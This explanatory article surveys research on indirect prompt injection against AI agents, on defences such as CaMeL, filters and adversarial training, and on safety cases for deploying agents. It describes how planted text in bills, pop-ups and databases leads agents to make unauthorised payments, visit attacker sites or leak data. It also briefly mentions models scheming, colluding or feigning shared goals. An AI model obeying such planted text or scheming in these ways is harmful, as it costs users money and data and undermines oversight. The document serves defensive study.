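*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested models from late 2025. In three weeks, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The agents in the scenarios used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

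Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates understate how often the models did something harmful, because they exclude attacks that the final answer revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about half of those also met the conditions on the final answer. Only 24 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions met those conditions, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts, four times its headline rate. The stricter count is useful for studying attacks that users won't notice, but someone whose assistant pays the wrong account may lose the money even if the assistant mentions it.

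The averages also don't show the large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of about 320 each. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. People didn't spread their attempts evenly, but some scenarios were probably much safer than others. A company deciding what to let an agent do would need the success rate for each scenario.

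An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts per scenario. In the competition, 1.0 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that needed about ten attempts per scenario and succeeded against the same model in 9 of the competition's 21 scenarios. Ten independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each would produce at least one success only about 10 percent of the time, so this attacker was probably also more skilled than the typical entrant.

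Attacks that worked on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked on others. The researchers retried 44 of these attacks on each of the other models, and the success rate ranged from 44 to 81 percent depending on the model. Attacks that worked on the least robust models rarely worked on the most robust ones. Someone who can't practise on a particular agent would therefore do best to practise on the most robust model available.

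Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. But a more skilled attacker can exceed the competition's rates, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did. The competition also tested models without filters or other protections, so its results don't measure how well a complete product would do.

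Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon, have done better in other tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the competition's organisers held further rounds up to August 2026 and then offered a bounty for attacks on complete agents.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn only what those attacks look like. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting 48 standard attacks to be less conspicuous, without changing the attacker's goal or where the text appeared. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 6 to 21 percent. Against TSGuard, a separate program that checks an agent's steps, it rose from 8 to 54 percent.

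One remedy is to train an attacker alongside the defender, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this with two copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker could plant text several times during a task and revise it after seeing how the defender reacted. Each model also trained against earlier versions of the other, partly so that the defender wouldn't forget how to resist old attacks.

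The defender's reward depended on both safety and usefulness:

- 1 if it finished the task and the attack failed
- −0.2 if the attack failed but it didn't finish the task
- −1 if the attack succeeded

A defender that refused to do anything would therefore score worse than one that worked safely.

Joint training reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3 to 25.8 percent. The researchers then had stronger models do the tasks while the trained attackers tried to interfere, and trained the defender to imitate the runs that completed the task safely. This reduced the rate to 0.2 percent. Under attack, the defender safely completed 76.2 percent of tasks, up from 39.6 percent before any of this training.

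Most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models, but joint training supplied the attacks for the demonstrations and gave the defender a better starting point. When the researchers used the same demonstrations on the original model, attacks still succeeded 6 percent of the time.

The 0.2 percent figure comes from tests against an attacker built on the same base model as the defender. On AgentLAB, an outside test in which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the attack success rate fell from 37.4 to 14.1 percent. The 14.1 percent figure is the better guide to how the defender would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

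Yang and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that kept changing, but their attacker was a search program that used a different model, GLM-5.2, to write attacks. The training cut the attacks' success rate from 36.4 to 4.2 percent.

### Filters on what the model says and does

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) compared nine setups, including one with no defence, using more than 20,000 attacks. Only output filtering withstood the attacks. The attacker was a user typing into a chat to extract three secrets from the developer's instructions. The test didn't cover harmful actions or instructions planted in documents.

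An input filter that combined fixed patterns with an AI classifier was the first defence to fail badly, after 39 rounds of ten attacks each. Among the defences without an output filter, the one that lasted longest stated the security rules at both the start and end of the prompt. It failed after 277 rounds but had leaked only 0.4 percent of the time in the first 25, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was.

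The output filter's perfect score shows that it blocked exact copies of text from the developer's instructions, but secrets could still have leaked in other forms. The filter blocked replies that repeated parts of the instructions word for word, and the scoring program counted only such replies as leaks. Both would have missed a secret that the model had reworded or encoded, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

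Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something from a setup that combined all the other defences. The scores were too low for any of those replies to have contained an exact copy of a secret, so the other defences together also kept exact copies from getting out, at least for these 5,000 attacks.

A filter protecting someone whose assistant pays bills would have to check actions as well as words, because a payment can go to the wrong account without containing a secret. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a check that blocks a payment unless the user has named the payee or the account's history includes them. In one test, a planted request fooled the model into trying to pay a stranger, and the check stopped the payment. But the check allows any transfer to a known payee, regardless of the attached message.

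### Detecting hostile web pages

A filter can also fail because it doesn't see the dangerous part of a page. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) imitated ten real websites and added ordinary-looking pop-ups. The button on each pop-up led to a harmful download, a fake sign-in page or a page asking for permissions. The screenshot that the agent saw didn't show where the button led.

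Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average across the defences. Without adaptation, the attacks already succeeded about 90 percent of the time against agents with no defence, and most of the defences barely lowered that rate, so adaptation could add little. It made a large difference against SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots. The success rate rose from 16 to 81 percent for agents that received both screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and links, and from 24 to 78 percent for agents that saw only screenshots.

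The researchers also retrained one detector on their attack pages. After that, no attack on those pages succeeded, but the detector raised false alarms on 39 percent of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77 percent for the other, up from about 1 percent. It seems to have learned mainly to flag pop-ups. The researchers don't report how it performed against an attacker who adapted to it.

All the agents in this test used small open models, so larger models might do better. The test also didn't include any built-in limits, such as a rule about which addresses the agent may visit. The browser has access to a button's destination even when the screenshot doesn't show it.

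### Paying a bill with CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a system called CaMeL that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. As Willison explains, CaMeL uses two models. The planning model takes the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reading model processes untrusted text but can't use tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

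Suppose a user asks such an assistant to pay the December bill:

1. The planning model, which hasn't seen the bill, writes a program that opens the bill, finds the account number and amount, and makes one payment.
2. The interpreter opens the bill and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The reading model finds the account number and the amount. The interpreter labels both as untrusted because they came from the bill.
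4. Before sending the money, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the user has named this payee or paid them before. If the payment fails the check, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Now suppose the bill contains a planted request for a second payment to a stranger. The program makes only one payment, so the request has no effect, even if it completely fools the reading model. This property is control-flow integrity, and one can write it as:

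- plan = *f*(user's request, descriptions of the tools)
- actions = plan(data)

The untrusted data appears only in the second line. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but can't add a new one.

Planted text can still make the reading model return the wrong account number. The program would then make its single planned payment to the attacker. Only the policy check in step 4 can stop this. Willison's 2023 proposal had the two models but no such policies, and the DeepMind researchers added them to close this gap.

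### What the guarantee leaves open

CaMeL can't detect whether a bill is forged or inflated. If the user wants to pay a new supplier, the account number has to come from the bill, even if the bill is forged. A rule limiting who can be paid also doesn't stop a known supplier from overcharging.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a test in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers place this case outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of any defence that relies only on tracking where data came from. It could block every payment based on the file, but then the agent couldn't do what its user asked.

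The planning model can also write a plan that gives the attacker control. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that let the file's contents determine which tools to use. An attack succeeded this way in two runs with policies switched off.

Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, when it inserts an untrusted value into text, it can start treating the value as trusted. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is correct. Garby and colleagues built an alternative, Randori, in a language for which they have a machine-checked proof that secret data can't influence public output, except through whether a program finishes. The proof covers this class of mistake, but it can't show that a bill is genuine.

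### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. These are the results with two of the models they used:

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
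| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The 48 runs were 16 tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates are rough. Even so, turning on CaMeL's policies clearly made it much less useful.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack without the policies, but this was a static test, which probably understates their benefit. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan wouldn't contain the steps the attack needed. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the remaining third, where the policies matter most.

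Randori completes more tasks because its planning model can decide, before the agent reads anything untrusted, that the program may trust certain data, such as the payment details in a particular file. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this trust by replacing the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to pay from.

Across a wider set of AgentDojo tasks, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The comparison required adapting CaMeL, so the figures may understate its performance.

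Asking the user to approve doubtful payments would recover some of the lost tasks. But CaMeL's designers acknowledge that people who get too many of these requests start approving them without reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

### Agents that call other agents

A guarantee for one agent may not hold when several work together. Suppose an office assistant reads a bill that contains an attacker's text and copies some of that text into a request for payment, which it sends to a separate payments agent. The payments agent treats the assistant as its user, so its planning model receives the attacker's text as a trusted instruction.

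Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this flaw with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. Text planted in the applicants' database made the last agent also email the data to an outsider. The first two agents followed their original plans.

To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues have agents send each other instructions and untrusted data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The fix matters despite the small drop from 0.2 percent, because the demonstrated attack shows that protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee control-flow integrity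 for the whole system.

### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL's policies work best when each tool has a clear meaning, such as sending money to a named account. An agent that operates a computer mostly clicks on points on a screen, and the same click might close a window or confirm a payment. The planning model also has to plan for whatever the screen may show without seeing it.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with many branches in advance. The programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. This method preserved control-flow integrity and kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before each step.

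An attacker can still mislead the reading model about what is on the screen and so make the program take a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to the attacker's site. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent was still following its plan.

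*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch a list of websites and tools it may use. If the task depends on a sensitive detail that no trusted source can supply, the agent asks the user for it before finalizing the plan. For a bill from a new supplier, the user would have to provide the account number, ideally after checking it with the supplier.

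## Combining protections into an argument for deployment

A company that wants an AI agent to pay its bills can train the model, filter its output and check every payment, but each protection has gaps, so someone still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries support such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

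### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement the developer wants to establish, such as "the agent pays only approved accounts". Evidence is what people have observed or proved, including test results and formal proofs. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim, which leaves readers to guess the reasoning.

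Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest building a case for an AI system in six steps:

1. Define what the developer wants to deploy, and where.
2. List the specific outcomes it must not cause.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into parts that are easier to analyse.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone.
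6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The sixth step matters for agents that call other agents. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, leaked job applicants' data because of a flaw in how they passed text to one another.

Black-hat work serves partly as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes red-teaming as empirical evidence, along with user studies and other tests. But Clymer and colleagues expect developers to struggle to show that their red team is about as good as the real attackers. In some evaluations, the red team plays the part of an AI model that its developers don't trust.

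Test results are also specific to a deployment. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) recommends rerunning the attacks in the setting where the system will operate, and again after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or its rules.

Black-hat analysts can also attack the argument itself by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency procedure, but there is evidence that it might not follow the procedure in a real emergency. The test result is still true, but it no longer shows that the company is prepared.

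### A short case for an office agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to read its email and pay bills from existing suppliers. An invented safety case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** For the next three months, text planted by outsiders will not make the agent pay an account that the company hasn't approved.
- **Supporting claim 1:** Every payment goes through a check that blocks any account not on the approved list.
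- **Supporting claim 2:** Outsiders can't get an account onto that list.
- **Test result:** A red team that knew the design made 2,000 attempts in two weeks. The model tried to pay the attacker 60 times, and the check blocked all 60 payments.

The argument is that planted text may fool the model, but the model can't pay a stranger if the check covers every payment and the list is sound. The test supports the first supporting claim. A reviewer then raises three defeaters:

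1. **The red team may have missed a way around the check.** The company gives the team a copy of the agent with five planted flaws, and it finds four. This partly answers the defeater. By the Bayes formula for an empty search, the team's failure on the real agent now counts for something, though the real flaws may be harder to find.
2. **An outsider could email an employee and ask to change a supplier's bank details.** The agent can't edit the list, but the employee can. The company answers this by requiring employees to phone the supplier first, using a number already on file. It will also have to check that they do.
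3. **An approved supplier could send an inflated bill.** This defeater stays open. The top claim could be true while the company lost money, because the claim covers only which accounts the agent pays.

The company can limit the third risk without removing it. If the agent may pay at most $5,000 a month without an employee's approval, inflated bills can cost the company at most $15,000 over the three months unless an employee approves one. The manager can then accept that risk or refuse to deploy the agent. Anyone who later adds a second payment tool has to reopen the case, since the first supporting claim may no longer be true.

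*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater, along with the reasons for it, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. The record should include dismissed defeaters, so that a later reviewer can check whether the dismissal was justified.

### When protections fail together

Developers often add several protections in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail in the same cases. For two protections *A* and *B*:

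- chance that both fail = chance that *A* fails × chance that *B* fails when *A* has failed

If two protections each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.01 percent of the time, or once in 10,000 cases. If the same cause always defeats both, they fail together 1 percent of the time, and the second protection adds nothing. If one cause defeats both in only 0.2 percent of cases and their other failures are independent, they fail together about 0.21 percent of the time, roughly 20 times as often as they would if all their failures were independent. An attacker who knows the shared cause will also trigger it far more often than it would occur by chance.

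*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) measured how often two safeguards miss the same action, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 percent of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5 percent. Both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their failures were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 percent had 5.2 percent in common, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent failures. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear improvement.

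A more accurate layer doesn't always help either. Yang added rules for cloud computing that cut the rule set's misses by about 20 percent, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. The good result for rules plus a judge also has limits. The rules missed 53 percent of actions from an area that the original rules weren't written for. The test was also static, and someone who had read the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

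Software engineers have met the same problem. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote a program from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). In a million random tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

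Redundancy still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Using several protections is therefore still worthwhile when their failures share causes, but the protections need to be measured together.

### Which alignment methods share causes of failure?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked this question about methods for making an AI safe in the first place. They chose seven methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail:

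- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
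- Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai then used published research and their own reasoning to judge which conditions would threaten each method:

| Method | How it works | Conditions that threaten it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
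| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |

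The first three methods are the easiest to add to current training, and they share five of the seven conditions. Using all three may therefore provide much less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only one threatening condition, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also argue that a less reliable method can deserve priority if it fails in different circumstances from the methods already in use.

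This is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but the table can't supply the probabilities that a safety case needs. It gives likely and unlikely conditions equal weight, and two methods could still fail together for a reason it doesn't list. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, iterated amplification is safe from early deception according to the table but may be prone to it according to the text. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory.

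### Measuring confidence in the argument

Extra layers help because an attacker has to get past all of them. Extra steps in an argument usually have the opposite effect, because the conclusion may be wrong if any one step is wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried two ways of calculating confidence in a conclusion from confidence in its parts, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

- **Product:** confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ
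- **Sum of doubts:** confidence is at least 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

The product method assumes that the parts are independent. The sum of doubts is more cautious and gives a minimum even if they aren't.

They applied both methods to part of a case about cyberattacks, which claimed that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. This part alone had seven components. If confidence in each were 95 percent, multiplying them would give only about 70 percent confidence in the claim. Reaching 95 percent would require about 99.3 percent confidence in every component. A full safety case has many more components, and some of them concern future events that nobody can estimate so precisely.

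The team also had 50 copies of an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, estimate how likely known defeaters were to hold. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters fell between 62 and 73 percent. The results varied little when the team repeated the exercise, but all 50 copies were the same model and could easily share an error.

The same paper's defeater checklist may be more useful than its numbers. It covers faulty reasoning, future uncertainty, overlooked interactions with other systems, and the writers' biases. It includes checking whether a key term keeps the same meaning throughout the case, and whether the evidence already assumes the conclusion, as when someone designs a test of a dangerous ability on the assumption that the AI lacks it.

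In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a larger example. RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people, wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The researchers first tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That case covered use inside Google and considered only severe harm, which reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wants to keep losses below $10 million and make physical injury very unlikely.

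The team wrote a new case and listed 18 defeaters. It had dealt with only one, by replacing the claim that the defeater attacked. Among those still open:

- Nobody had explained where the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 came from.
- Two supporting claims relied on the same testing method, so one weakness in the method could undermine both.
- Several protections were supposed to be enough together, but nobody had shown that they had no shared cause of failure.
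- Employees might change how they worked as they got used to the agent, in ways nobody could foresee.

The team didn't recommend deployment. The only decision left was whether RobotCorp should invest in better protections and more evidence. The example shows how open defeaters can change a decision without proving that the system is dangerous. RobotCorp is fictional, though, so the example can't show that a real company under commercial pressure would respond the same way.

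### When the developer writes the case

The developer usually writes the safety case and usually wants to release the product. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that people in this position tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. For example, they might test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are too hard, then treat the model's failure as a sign of safety. Feakins and colleagues describe the risk of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

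They also object that AI safety cases focus too much on testing finished models. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because the test flights succeeded.

One reply is to have the developer argue for safety and other people argue against it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that the writers first criticise their own case, then give it to colleagues outside the project, and finally to outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

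Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that regulators consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant as a replacement for safety cases. The rejection is a reason for caution, but outside reviewers have since found written counterarguments useful.

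Six such reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each working about one day a week for three months. The case argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), they challenge the case's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Serious accidents have happened without anyone needing to hide what they were doing. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

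The reviewers also found that DeepMind had listed defeaters without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. They judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Their criticisms would matter less if the case was only a research exercise. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that the company has considered enough threats. The report also includes a review by Claude, which isn't independent because the report assesses Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

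An earlier report, from February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. That conclusion is a defeater for the argument, but it doesn't show that the risk was high. METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

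Access limits what outside reviewers can find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish its results.

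METR saw extensive private data for its next review, in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether its findings depended on anything redacted. METR agreed in the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check either judgement, because some of the evidence remains private.
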